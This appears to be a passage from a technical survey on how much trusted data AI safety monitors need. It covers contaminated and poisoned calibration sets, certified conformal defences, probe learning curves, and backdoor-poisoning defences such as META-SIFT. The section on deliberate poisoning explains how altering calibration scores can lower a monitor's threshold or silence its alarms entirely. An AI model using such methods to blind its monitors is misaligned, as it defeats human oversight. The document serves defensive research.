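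| No cleaning | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Naive-Trim | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Label-Trim, 50 labels | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| Clean cases among 50 random checks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| All bad cases removed | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.96 |

Naive-Trim detected the most, but only because it used a far looser threshold than the operator asked for. Label-Trim recovered most of the detection lost to contamination, and nearly all of it when 1% or 3% of the set was bad. Throwing away the contaminated set and keeping only the clean cases among 50 random checks was useless at a 1% limit, which requires at least 99 cases. At a 3% limit, the small clean set worked, but it beat the uncleaned set only when 5% of the uncleaned set was bad, and the margin was within the error bars.

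The results were similar on shuttle, a standard benchmark of tabular data, with a 2% limit on the false-alarm rate. When 3% of the calibration set was bad, 40 to 50 labels raised detection almost to the level reached with a perfectly clean set. Using more than 50 labels violated the theorem's condition, but the false-alarm rate still met the limit. The researchers also contaminated the detector's training data at the same rate as the calibration data. As contamination rose, the detector got worse at ranking bad cases at the top, and 50 labels found a smaller share of them. None of the bad cases in these tests came from someone trying to evade the detector.

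Without any labels, there is a limit to what cleaning can achieve. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, considers an operator who recalibrates on unlabelled traffic after harmless inputs have changed. Imagine attacks that look exactly like the most unusual α of harmless inputs. If a share π of traffic consists of such attacks, that tail holds π + α(1 − π) of the traffic instead of α. But the same traffic could arise with no attacks at all, if harmless users had simply become more unusual. To respect the false-alarm limit in that second world, the monitor can flag only a share α of the traffic. Since it cannot tell cases in the tail apart, it catches at most

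α / (π + α(1 − π))

of the attacks. With a 10% limit and 5% attacks, the cap is 69%. With a 1% limit and 1% attacks, it is about 50%, and with a 0.1% limit it is 9%. Attacks that stand out from unusual harmless inputs are easier to catch, but an operator with no labels cannot verify that the attacks in the traffic are of that type.

### Deliberate poisoning

An attacker who can edit the calibration set has more options than random contamination provides. Altering k cases can move the threshold by up to k places in either direction. In the 999-case example, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. If an attacker replaces five of the highest harmless scores with low ones, the threshold drops to what was the 15th-highest score and the average FPR rises to 1.5%. Replacing ten raises it to 2%. If the attacker instead raises ten low scores above everything else, the monitor flags nothing, which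 most attackers would presumably prefer.

Research on certified defences mostly concerns image classifiers that output a prediction set, a short list of labels that should include the true one with, say, 90% probability. In monitoring terms, a true label missing from the list corresponds fairly directly to a false alarm, and a wrong label that stays on the list corresponds to a missed attack.

*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) assumes that an attacker has altered at most k calibration cases. Its defence uses the most cautious threshold that could result from undoing up to k changes. If no more than k cases were altered, the true label is on the list at least at the target rate. On CIFAR-10, one maliciously changed label reduced coverage without the defence from 89.7% to 87.2%, and two reduced it to 85.9%. The defence restored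 coverage to about 90% in both cases, but the average list grew from 1.41 labels to 1.58 and 1.62 respectively.

The lists were longer when the attacker could alter the images themselves. They averaged 7.3 of the ten labels when the attacker might have changed every calibration image by a small amount (a distance of 0.25 in pixel space).

This guarantee protects only against omitting true labels. A monitor built the same way would be certified against extra false alarms, but it would be easier to keep from raising an alarm at all. With ten places above the threshold and nine possibly altered cases, the cautious choice is to raise the threshold to the highest calibration score. With ten altered cases that could have had any score, the monitor could never raise an alarm.

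Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, offer a guarantee in both directions. They split the calibration set into parts using a fixed function of each case's content, compute a threshold from each part, and combine the parts' results by vote. An attacker who adds or deletes one case, or changes its label, can affect only one part.

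The experiments used 1,000 calibration images, 22 parts and a target of 90%, so a label stays on the list if at least 18 of the 22 parts accept it. If a monitor raised an alarm whenever a case fell short of that threshold, five rejections would be enough to trigger one. An attacker would need to control five parts to cause a false alarm on a case that all 22 accept, but 18 to suppress an alarm that all 22 support. The results show the same asymmetry. With four poisoned cases, more than 93% of the lists were provably safe from losing a label. With 15, more than 87% were provably safe from gaining one, which corresponds to protection against suppressed alarms, the kind a safety monitor mainly needs.

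Splitting the calibration set into parts requires a larger set, because each part must be big enough to support the limit alone. With 22 equal parts, a 10% limit takes at least 198 cases, a 1% limit takes 2,178 and a 0.1% limit takes 21,978. Each part also needs spare cases in case the attacker deletes some. Protecting the data that trains the score is harder. With a similar voting scheme for training data, four poisoned cases left only 34% of the lists provably safe from losing a label.

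*Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) considers several organisations that pool calibration scores without sharing the underlying data. A dishonest member can report all zeros to lower the threshold, or all maximum scores to raise it. Zhang and colleagues also mention EnCP, a 2026 defence that again partitions the data and takes a vote. All of these defences need some bound on how much data the attacker controls.

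Contamination can also build up without an attacker if a monitor adds to its own reference set. Balachandran studied detectors that keep a dictionary of suspected outliers and add a fixed share of each incoming batch to it. Even when a batch is entirely harmless, its most unusual cases go in. Similar harmless cases then look more suspicious, so more of them are added. If a share ρ of the dictionary is wrong, the chance that the next entry is wrong is about a + bρ. For b below 1, the wrong share settles at a/(1 − b), capped at 100%.

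Balachandran measured b at about 0.95 across 96 combinations of models and datasets covering images, text and documents. At that value, a base error rate of 1% grows to 20%, and one of 5% or more fills the dictionary with mistakes. When outliers were rare and arrived in bursts, harmless cases grew to more than 90% of the "outlier" dictionary, and average AUROC fell by 0.163. Judging new entries only against a frozen set of known harmless cases prevented past mistakes from influencing later admissions, and the share of wrong entries then never exceeded 11.1%. This guarantee holds only if the frozen set still matches current harmless inputs.

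### What a few verified examples can rescue

Operators often have a small, carefully checked data set and a much larger unchecked one. Bashari and colleagues leave open how to use the small set to clean the large one safely. Heavy contamination is fairly easy to detect. In simulations for *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025), 20 clean cases were almost always enough to detect that 30% of a batch of 100 was bad. Contamination of 1% is much harder to detect, but it can stop a monitor with a 1% limit from raising alarms.

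Another approach is to calibrate on both sets together. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) combines a few real calibration cases with many from another source, such as a generative model. According to the overview *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025), a generalised version guarantees that the error rate exceeds its limit by at most an amount that depends on the total variation distance between the two sources. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If 1% of the large set is bad and the rest matches the small one, the distance can be as much as 1%. Exceeding the limit by one percentage point would be acceptable if the limit were 10%, but would double the permitted error rate if it were 1%.

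*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies a more ambitious version of the problem, called semi-verified learning, in which most of the large set may be bad. The learner receives n data points. A fraction g of them are genuine draws from the distribution of interest, but the learner doesn't know which. The rest are arbitrary, and an adversary may have chosen them after seeing the genuine ones. The learner also receives k verified points, which are known to come from the distribution of interest.

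Without the verified points, no method can always find the right answer once g is a half or less. If half the data has one average and half has another, nothing in the data shows which half is genuine. A learner could still report both averages, which is the approach of list-decodable learning. The algorithm outputs at most m candidate answers and guarantees that at least one is accurate to within a stated error.

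Checks against verified examples can then identify the right candidate. Suppose there are ten candidates, the right one passes every check, and each wrong one fails on 10% of verified examples. A wrong candidate passes N checks with probability 0.9ᴺ, which is at most e^(−0.1N). For 95% confidence that no wrong candidate passes them all, 53 checks are enough, since 10 × e^(−0.1N) is then below 0.05. (Using 0.9ᴺ and counting only the nine wrong candidates reduces this to 50.) With 100 candidates, the same bound gives 77. The number of verified examples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, as Charikar and colleagues note.

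The bound is much more sensitive to how often the wrong candidates fail. If each fails on 1% of examples, the bound rises to 530, and at 0.1% to about 5,300. It therefore takes many examples to tell apart candidates that differ only on rare inputs, which are often the inputs a safety monitor is meant to catch.

The conversion between the two problems also works in the other direction. If k verified points are enough to learn something, an algorithm can draw groups of k points from the untrusted data and treat each group as verified. If a fraction g of the data is genuine, about (1/g)ᵏ groups should include one that is entirely genuine, so the algorithm can produce a list of about that many candidate answers.

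The main theorem of Charikar and colleagues shows how far a learner can narrow the search for good parameters using only untrusted data. It applies when the learner minimises an average of convex losses, one for each data point. Let g be the fraction of the data that is genuine, r the radius of the space of possible parameters, and S a measure of how much the gradients of the genuine losses vary in their most variable direction. The algorithm finds a small ellipse containing at least one parameter whose expected loss is within a constant times Sr/√g of the best possible. If the losses also curve upwards at a minimum rate, the algorithm can output a list of little more than 1/g candidates, at least one of which is close to the best parameter. When 10% of the data is genuine, the list can have as few as ten candidates.

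The algorithm gives each data point its own parameters and forces all the parameters to stay within a small ellipse. Bad points can affect the others only by changing the ellipse's shape. The algorithm removes bad points that change it substantially, because they show up as outliers, and those too similar to the genuine data to be detected cannot do much harm.

In some settings, one verified point is then enough to choose a good parameter from the ellipse, although with only moderate confidence. The results are strong for estimating an average in many dimensions, such as the typical activations on harmless inputs, but weak for linear classification. With the logistic loss often used to train activation probes, the guarantee may be no better than what a classifier achieves by giving every input a probability of 50%, and Charikar and colleagues call the bound "essentially vacuous" in that case.

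The accuracy of the list matters too, because verified data can only be used to choose among the answers on it. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that even the best entry in earlier algorithms' lists was rather inaccurate, and it develops more accurate lists for estimating averages. The best achievable error for semi-verified learning is still an open question.

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, show that the genuine share can be tiny if each source provides several pieces of information. Their setting has n items, each with a true yes-or-no value, which could be whether a conversation is harmless. Each reviewer judges r random items. A share g of the reviewers are good, meaning that they get each item wrong independently with probability at most p, which is below a half. The others may answer in any way, and may coordinate. If

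g > 1/(2 − 2p)ʳ,

then verifying a constant number of random items is enough to recover nearly all n values. "Constant" means that the number does not grow with n. When reviewers judge ten items each and good ones never err, it is enough for slightly more than one reviewer in 1,024 to be good. With a 10% error rate, the requirement rises to about one in 357.

Any group of r items has 2ʳ possible patterns of answers. If more than 1/2ʳ of the reviewers are good and never err, the true pattern always receives more than 1/2ʳ of the reviews. Some other pattern must then receive less than 1/2ʳ, so the learner can rule it out. Ruling out one pattern for every group of r items leaves only a limited number of substantially different solutions, and the learner uses the verified items to choose among them. When the fraction of good reviewers, g, is exactly 1/2ʳ, the bad reviewers can make all patterns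 equally common, and the reviews then contain no information.

The result shows what is possible but would be hard to use directly. It requires roughly nʳ reviewers, which is a billion for 1,000 items and three judgments each. The fast version of the algorithm also needs many verified items, a number that grows with 2²ʳ and is about a million when r is ten. A slower method needs far fewer, on the order of (r log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε, where ε is the tolerated share of wrong values and δ is the chance of failure. For ten judgments each and 5% for both ε and δ, that is about 660 before constant factors.

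Several of the assumptions behind these results may not hold for deployed monitors. The verified examples have to be random draws from the population of interest, but people tend to verify what is short, clear or already in a benchmark. The genuine data has to follow one distribution, but real users change what they ask for. The checker has to be right, which is hard to ensure when the question is whether a long agent run was subtly harmful. Meister and Valiant's model assumes that good reviewers make independent mistakes, but copies of one language model will tend to misjudge the same conversations, so a thousand copies do not count as a thousand reviewers.

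The guarantee of getting "nearly all" values right can also be too weak. Meister and Valiant give an example in which the reviews rule out only the possibility that all r items in a group are "no". Up to r − 1 of the n items could then be "no", and the number of items to verify to find them would grow in proportion to n. If "no" means harmful and r is 11, ten attacks could remain among 999 supposedly harmless cases, enough to stop the monitor in the opening example from raising alarms.

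## Learning-curve experiments on detectors

The minimum sample sizes given so far are for setting a threshold on a monitor's score. The monitor first needs a score that separates harmful cases from harmless ones, and no general formula gives the number of examples needed to learn it. Researchers measure this with learning curves. They train the same detector on samples of increasing size, test each version on the same held-out cases, and look for the point where more data stops helping. They usually repeat this with several random samples of each size, because the results of training on ten examples depend heavily on which ten are used.

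Most learning curves plot AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. Even if a probe's AUROC stops rising after 80 examples, its operator could still need 299 separate harmless cases to be 95% confident that the probe meets a 1% false-alarm limit. Most of these experiments also train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, so "80 examples" means 40 of each. They do not show how many examples an anomaly detector would need if it were trained only on harmless ones.

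### Covering different kinds of conversation

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, compared probes for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone who followed it, and whether a reply did what the user asked. Checkervarty trained the probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations written by four language models, usually with eight random samples of each size, and tested them on 14 datasets, four to six per concept.

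Checkervarty calls a curve saturated once no further doubling of the data raises AUROC by more than 0.01. For probes on the Gemma-3-27B model, the curves for high-stakes situations saturated at 110 to 170 examples and those for harmful replies at 110 to 350. Two of the four instruction-following curves saturated at 350, and the other two were still rising at 590. Using 80 examples instead of 590 reduced AUROC by at most 0.024 for high-stakes situations and 0.055 for harmful replies, but by 0.076 to 0.208 for instruction following.

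The exact saturation points are uncertain because random variation between samples was nearly as large as the 0.01 cutoff. They also depend on the model, and on three smaller models, ten of 18 curves were still rising at 590 examples.

To compare curves that level off at different heights, Checkervarty fitted each one with

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k)),

where A(n) is the AUROC with n examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches and k is its steepness. The remaining parameter, m, is the half-gain size, the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its total improvement. Half is a long way from all of it. If k is 1, reaching 90% of the improvement takes nine times the half-gain size.

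The median half-gain size was 22 examples for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction following. The concept and test dataset together explained 42% to 45% of the variation in the logarithm of the half-gain size, while the probed model, generating model and prompt together explained less than 10%.

Instruction following had six test datasets, each with its own kind of failure, such as refusing a harmless request, contradicting a supplied document or answering an earlier question again. A mixture of six kinds might need more data because each kind makes up only a sixth of it. To test this, Checkervarty trained probes for each test dataset on examples of that dataset's kind only, on the full mixture, and on the mixture without that kind. The table gives medians for synthetic examples, with those for real examples in brackets.

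| Concept | Half-gain size, own kind only | Half-gain size, full mixture | Share of improvement kept without own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 7 (12) | 8 (16) | 95% (95%) |
| Harmful replies | 7 (9) | 18 (20) | 90% (76%) |
| Instruction following | 11 (17) | 117 (75) | 67% (51%) |

All three concepts needed similar amounts of data when training and test examples were of the same kind. The difference came from how well training on one kind of example carried over to other kinds. Training on a medical transcript helps a probe recognise a high-stakes tool call, but a probe trained on real examples of unjustified refusals did little better than chance on the other instruction-following failures. Checkervarty attributes most of the gap between instruction following and the other two concepts to this poor transfer (79% on synthetic data and 66% on real data).

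This suggests a way to plan a dataset. The operator lists the K kinds of conversation the monitor should cover, generates some examples of each, trains a probe on one kind at a time and measures its AUROC on the others. If the average AUROC is T, the mixture needs about 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T) times as many examples as one kind would need alone. The multiplier is 1 if the kinds substitute perfectly for each other (T = 1) and K if they don't substitute at all (T = 0.5). For real instruction-following data, K is 6 and T is 0.59, which gives a multiplier of 5.1. A single kind has a half-gain size of 17, so the predicted size for the mixture is 87, and the measured size is 75. The predicted multiplier was within a factor of two of the measured one for 12 of the 14 test datasets on real data, but for only eight of 13 on synthetic data.

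The rule cannot account for a kind of attack that nobody thought to list. MTK, for example, missed nearly all SAA jailbreaks until its reference set included similar prompts.

Checkervarty's sample counts also leave out some trusted data. To decide when to stop training each probe, Checkervarty tested it on real labelled conversations from the same sources as the test datasets, using 1,908 for high-stakes situations, 290 for harmful replies and 404 for instruction following. A probe that needed only 80 synthetic examples therefore also used at least 290 real ones.

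An operator with that many real examples might get better results by training on them. When Checkervarty did this, using synthetic data to decide when to stop, the harmful-reply probe reached an AUROC of 0.948 with 170 real conversations, compared with at best 0.907 with 590 synthetic ones. For instruction following, 300 real conversations gave 0.969, compared with 0.932 for the best synthetic set of 590.

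Synthetic data was better when the prompt used to generate it described the test datasets, as the prompts behind the saturation points above did. When the prompt gave only a definition of the concept and one example, the instruction-following probes averaged an AUROC of 0.71 with 590 examples. A curve can also level off early at a poor score. On Ant-HH, one of the harmful-reply datasets, the average was only 0.736 with 590 examples, which may be partly due to wrong labels in the test data.

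### Harder examples and up to a million labels

Results like these could make probes seem to need little training data only because the tests are easy. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) checked 14 public safety datasets and found that a classifier based only on which words appear reached AUROCs of 0.70 to 1.00. With 32 labels, an activation probe reached at least 0.90 on seven of the datasets. On such data, a learning curve may mostly measure how quickly the probe learns telltale words.

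Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets from minimal pairs, examples that differ only in the words that determine the label. In one pair, the harmful question is which home printer makes passable banknotes, and the harmless one is the same question about stage money. They trained probes on 32 to a million labelled examples, using 20 models from five families. The table shows how many labels their more complex probe needed on Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

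| Task | 7B model, AUROC 0.90 | 72B model, AUROC 0.90 | 72B model, AUROC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 920 | 120 | 790 |
| Sycophancy | 3,000 | 780 | 2,200 |
| Prompt injection | 8,200 | 1,300 | 83,000 |
| True or false statements | Not reached | 2,900 | Not reached |
| Jailbreak | Not reached | 20,000 | Not reached |
| Policy violation | 220,000 | 88,000 | Not reached |

"Not reached" means a million labels were not enough. On the 72B model, the number of labels needed to reach the same target AUROC varies by a factor of more than 700 between tasks. Wrapping harmful requests in jailbreak text raised the requirement from 120 labels to 20,000.

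Wu and Wei describe the curves with two formulas. They define error as 1 − AUROC, so a probe that guesses at random has an error of 0.5. With unlimited labels, the error falls to a floor F = A/N^α, where N is the number of model parameters in billions. With D labels, the error is

F + (0.5 − F) × B / (B + D√N).

The fitted constants A, α and B are about 0.147, 0.216 and 3,400 for true and false statements on Qwen2.5, so the error floor for the 7B model is about 0.095. The formula predicts an error of 0.14 with 10,000 labels and 0.10 with 100,000, so the additional 90,000 labels reduce the error less than the first few thousand do. The operator would need a larger model to get well below 0.095, which may not be an option when monitoring a particular deployed model.

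Larger models also approach their floors with fewer labels. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the number of labels needed to get halfway from chance to the floor fell from 8,200 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 240 for the largest. The formulas can help with planning. When Wu and Wei fitted them to a family's smaller models and predicted the next size up, 72% of the predictions were off by at most 0.02. But if the target error is 0.05, being off by 0.02 could change the estimate of labels needed by a large factor.

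The best probe design also depends on the amount of data. On the 32B model, a simple probe that reads only the last token beat the more complex one on true and false statements until there were about 9,100 labels.

These results are compatible with Checkervarty's, since the tasks are different and saturation is not the same as reaching a target. On the prompt-injection task, the 32B model needed 2,400 labels for an AUROC of 0.90 and 530,000 for 0.95, an average gain of about 0.006 per doubling of the labels. Because that gain is below Checkervarty's cutoff of 0.01, the curve could count as saturated at 2,400 labels, even though adding labels later halved its error (1 − AUROC).

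Even a probe trained on a million labels may fail to detect new attacks. In the jailbreak dataset, Wu and Wei kept each pair of requests together in either the training or the test data, but both sets used the same collection of 261 jailbreak templates and encodings. The curves therefore measure how well a probe recognises new requests inside familiar jailbreaks.

Other learning curves fall between these extremes. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), probes on six models reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 with 90 examples and 0.89 to 0.96 with 900. The paper notes diminishing gains beyond 450 examples, but five of the six probes still improved by more than 0.01 between 450 and 900 examples. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), a second classifier is trained on how a probe's score changes over the course of a text. The classifier's performance rose steeply up to a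 few thousand examples, in addition to those used to train the probe.

### A handful of harmful examples

Operators may have thousands of harmless examples but only a few confirmed cases of the behaviour they want to catch. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether the extra harmless data helps. They used two stand-ins for rare misbehaviour, spam emails from the Enron-Spam dataset and dishonest answers from the MASK benchmark. They trained probes on a small number of these positive examples and compared adding an equal number of negative examples with adding all the negatives available (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

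Most of the probes were trained with examples weighted so that both classes counted equally overall. With three spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones, each spam email counted as much as 583 ordinary ones. The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the results, averaged over the five best probe designs. The last row is for probes trained on emails and tested on text messages.

| Test data | AUROC, 1–10 positives | TPR at 1% FPR, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | TPR at 1% FPR, 50–150 positives |
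|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | +0.045 | +9.3 points | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| MASK answers | +0.055 | +3.4 points | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| SMS spam | +0.012 | −3.1 points | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

Extra harmless data clearly helped when harmful examples were scarce and the test data resembled the training data. On text messages, it made detection at a 1% false positive rate worse, possibly because a probe learns from 1,750 ordinary emails what ordinary emails look like, which is less useful for judging texts. So a large trusted set can partly make up for a shortage of harmful examples, but perhaps only while the monitor's inputs resemble its training data.

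Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write new spam based on one to ten real examples. For the five best designs, adding enough synthetic spam to double the number of positives raised AUROC by 0.026 and the TPR at a 1% FPR by 10.4 points. This was about as good as doubling the number of real examples. Using synthetic spam to increase the positives tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse on average, especially when there were very few real examples. Some of the synthetic emails were nearly identical, and the probes may have learned GPT-4o mini's writing style.

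This approach may be harder to use for the rare misbehaviour that motivates the study. People can easily judge whether a synthetic spam email is realistic. But Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that if the target is a new form of deception by an advanced model, the suspected model may be the only system able to write examples.

For rare misalignment, the title's claim of reliability is stronger than the evidence supports. Spam is an easy concept for current models, and the researchers kept only the emails that the model could classify correctly. They also chose the five best designs from the experimental results, which an operator with three positive examples could not do reliably. A strength is that the main results use fixed training settings, so they do not depend on extra labelled positives for tuning.

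### Adding examples from deployment

Another option is to train on plentiful synthetic data first and then add a few real examples. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations, using about 8,000 synthetic conversations. They then continued training on up to 256 examples, half of them high-stakes, from the datasets used for testing.

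Adding just 32 real examples improved the probes. With more, they outperformed the strongest competing monitor, Llama-3.3-70B itself prompted to classify the conversation. Synthetic data helped less as the number of real examples grew, but even with 256 real examples, probes also trained on synthetic data did better than probes trained only on real examples. Training on the synthetic data first and the real examples afterwards worked slightly better than mixing the two from the start.

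Checkervarty later trained probes on a different model, using only real examples from the same four sources. Average AUROC was 0.840 with 30 examples, 0.903 with 80 and 0.961 with 590. With 590 synthetic examples, it was between 0.926 and 0.948, depending on which model wrote them.

Even 32 examples can take a lot of work to find. McKenzie and colleagues drew theirs from datasets that already had labels. If 1% of a service's conversations are high-stakes, an operator who checks conversations at random has to read about 1,600 to find 16 high-stakes ones. If the rate is one in 10,000, the operator has to read about 160,000. A probe trained on synthetic data could be used to choose which conversations to check, but this would only find examples the probe already detects.

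The real examples also came from the same datasets as the test cases, so the experiment shows the value of examples that match the monitor's future inputs. If users change what they ask for, 32 examples from last month may help less. GPT-4o labelled both the synthetic and the real data, so some of the improvement might come from learning how GPT-4o labels particular types of conversation, though the researchers' own annotations mostly matched its labels.

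### Performance at low false-alarm rates

The best probe in the study by McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.91 but caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate. The best language-model monitor caught 55%. Half the test cases were high-stakes, so about 98% of the probe's alarms would be correct. If one conversation in 10,000 were high-stakes, the same probe would raise about 233 false alarms for every true one. Balanced test data can therefore make a monitor look much more usable than it would be in deployment, even though it doesn't distort the true or false positive rate.

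A small rise in AUROC can raise the detection rate a lot at low FPRs. If the scores of harmful and harmless cases follow two normal distributions with the same spread, the AUROC determines the detection rate at each FPR.

| AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.98 | 72% | 43% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |

Under this assumption, going from 0.98 to 0.99 lets a monitor catch an extra 11% of attacks at a 1% FPR and 15% at 0.1%. An operator who stopped collecting data because the last doubling added only 0.01 might be giving up a gain of this size.

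Real scores rarely follow such simple distributions, and AUROC and detection at a fixed false-positive rate (FPR) can even move in opposite directions. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's experiments, extra negatives raised AUROC on text messages but lowered detection at a 1% FPR when positives were scarce. On MASK, with 50 to 150 positives, extra negatives added only 0.007 to AUROC but 4.1 points to detection. The point where AUROC levels off is therefore a poor guide to how much data a monitor with a strict false-alarm limit needs.

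Some test sets are too small to measure low FPRs. Both McKenzie and colleagues and Checkervarty used a dataset of doctor–patient conversations with 86 test cases, 43 of them low-stakes. One false alarm among those 43 gives an FPR of 2.3%, so a limit of 1% allows none. Wu and Wei used 36,000 test cases per task, half of them harmless, which is enough to measure an FPR of 0.1%.

The choice of harmless test cases also affects the FPR. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10 and discarded those rated 4 to 7. This made the labels more reliable but removed many of the borderline cases most likely to cause false alarms. In Wu and Wei's general-harm dataset, every harmless request closely resembles a harmful one, such as the question about printing stage money. Because most requests in ordinary traffic are not like this, a monitor's FPR there could be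 far lower than on Wu and Wei's test set. It could also be higher than on a test set without borderline cases.

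## Experiments with bad examples in the trusted set

Learning curves, which measure how much a detector improves with extra examples, assume that the labels are mostly right. Other experiments mix bad examples into the trusted set and measure the drop in performance. The results range from near-total failure with one bad image in 100 to no loss when 30% of the set was bad. Theory covers contaminated calibration sets fairly well, but most of these experiments contaminate the reference set.

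### Five image defences from before 2023

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five defences against data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data. All five were leading methods or popular baselines at the time, and each needs a small set of clean images. The frequency detector checks an image's frequency spectrum for signs of tampering, and MNTD checks whether a model contains a backdoor. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU are meant to remove a backdoor from a model. MW-Net is meant to train an accurate model on data with many wrong labels.

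The experiments tested the first four defences against BadNets, an attack that stamps a small patch on some training images and gives them a label the attacker chooses. The trained model then gives that label to any image with the patch. For MW-Net, 20% of the training labels were wrong.

| Defence | Measure | Guessing or no defence | Clean set | Impure set | Bad examples in impure set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
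| Frequency detector | Poisoned images caught | 50% | 99.95% | 3.11% | 1 in 100 |
| MNTD | AUROC | 50% | 99.92% | 62.78% | 10 in 1,000 |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success (lower is better) | 97.4% | 18.83% | 62.67% | 30 in 1,000 |
| I-BAU | Attack success (lower is better) | 97.4% | 12.58% | 81.82% | 8 in 1,000 |
| MW-Net | Model accuracy | 69.99% | 91.18% | 81.84% | 20 in 100 |

The frequency detector probably failed because BadNets puts the same patch on every image, so one patched image labeled "clean" may be enough to teach a classifier that the patch is harmless. MNTD uses its clean set to train 256 clean models and 256 poisoned ones, then learns to tell them apart. If the set contains patched images, some of the "clean" models may have the backdoor too.

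Neural Cleanse and I-BAU both add a trigger to some of the clean images and retrain the model so that it stops associating the trigger with the attacker's label. An image in the trusted set that already carries the real trigger and the attacker's label counteracts this retraining. I-BAU is more sensitive to such images because, according to Zeng and colleagues, it adds the trigger to fewer clean images, so a few bad examples can outweigh them.

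MW-Net was the most robust to bad examples in the trusted set. It weights the training examples so that the model does well on the trusted set. Even when a fifth of that set had wrong labels, MW-Net kept more than half of its improvement over no defence.

The result for the frequency detector may depend on which bad image gets in. In another experiment in the paper, the detector used 100 images drawn at random from training data that was 5% poisoned, so on average five would have been bad. It still caught 44.88% of BadNets images, compared with 89.27% when the set was clean. Against an attack with a nearly invisible trigger, the same kind of random set reduced the catch rate from 99.99% to 0.23%.

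### Picking out clean examples

Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies to test whether people could assemble a pure enough set. Each inspector judged whether each of 1,000 small photographs, 10% of which were poisoned, was clean and matched its label. The study covered 16 attacks, with three inspectors for each.

Inspectors missed 8.3% of the poisoned images when the attack changed only labels, and 10.8% on average when it changed both the image and the label. When the attack altered the image slightly and left the label correct, they missed more than 86%, compared with about 90% for random guessing. They also rejected 9.1% of the clean images.

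At these rates, inspection would cut contamination from 10% to about 1.3% for attacks that change both image and label, which is still more than the 0.8% that defeated I-BAU. For attacks that change only the image, contamination would fall only to about 9.5%. Label-Trim relies on people to confirm the bad cases, so it would not help much against image-only attacks.

Automated tools were no more reliable. The researchers tried five tools that score how unusual each image is, and kept the most ordinary images of each class. Across four attacks, the images a tool kept from the attacked class were never more than 94% clean. The tools did worse than random selection in half of the 20 combinations of tool and attack, and one tool kept only poisoned images from that class in one of the attacks.

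META-SIFT, the researchers' own method, uses the fact that a model trained only on clean data makes large errors on poisoned data. For example, a model trained on correctly labelled photos will have a high loss on a photo of a cat labelled "dog". META-SIFT therefore looks for a split of the dataset where training on one part gives the highest possible loss on the other. There are too many splits to try them all, so META-SIFT gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, where a high weight means that the image probably belongs in the clean part.

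META-SIFT uses a small network to set a weight for each image. It first trains a classifier on the whole dataset once, with every weight equal to 1. It then goes through the data again in batches. For each batch, it makes a trial update to the classifier, adjusts the small network so that images with a high loss tend to get low weights, and updates the classifier using the new weights. It runs this whole process five times from different random starting points. Each of the five pairs of networks then assigns a weight to a randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copy of every image. META-SIFT averages the five weights and keeps the images with the highest averages in each class.

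None of the 1,000 images META-SIFT selected from CIFAR-10 was poisoned under any of the 12 attacks tested, even when 40% of the affected data was bad. The selected images worked about as well as clean ones. With them, I-BAU reduced the success rate of BadNets to 10.65%, compared with 96.55% when it used a random sample of the poisoned data.

META-SIFT can reliably pick out only about 5% of a dataset, and it needs most of the data to be clean. When half the affected data was poisoned, between 12% and 32% of the images it selected from that data were bad, depending on the attack. The researchers also added noise to poisoned images to try to get them past META-SIFT, but the selected set stayed clean. However, in one of the three attacks they modified, the noise also reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to below 10%, so that test provides little evidence about how META-SIFT would handle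 an attacker who can hide the images and keep the attack working.

The selected images may not be representative either, because META-SIFT tends to pick images whose weight stays high after cropping and blurring. That is acceptable for the defences in the table, but calibrating a monitor on such images would probably set its threshold too low, because they would include few unusual harmless cases.

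### Do trusted examples account for an output?

The functional-attribution detector that Keenan and colleagues presented at the 2026 ICML conference does not train a classifier on its trusted set. It compares how the losses on new and trusted inputs respond to small changes in the model's weights, in five steps:

1. The operator divides the trusted examples into a sampling set, which guides the changes to the weights, and a reference set for comparison.
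2. The detector records the model's original answer to every reference example and every new input. It treats these answers as the labels, because the right answers to new inputs are unknown.
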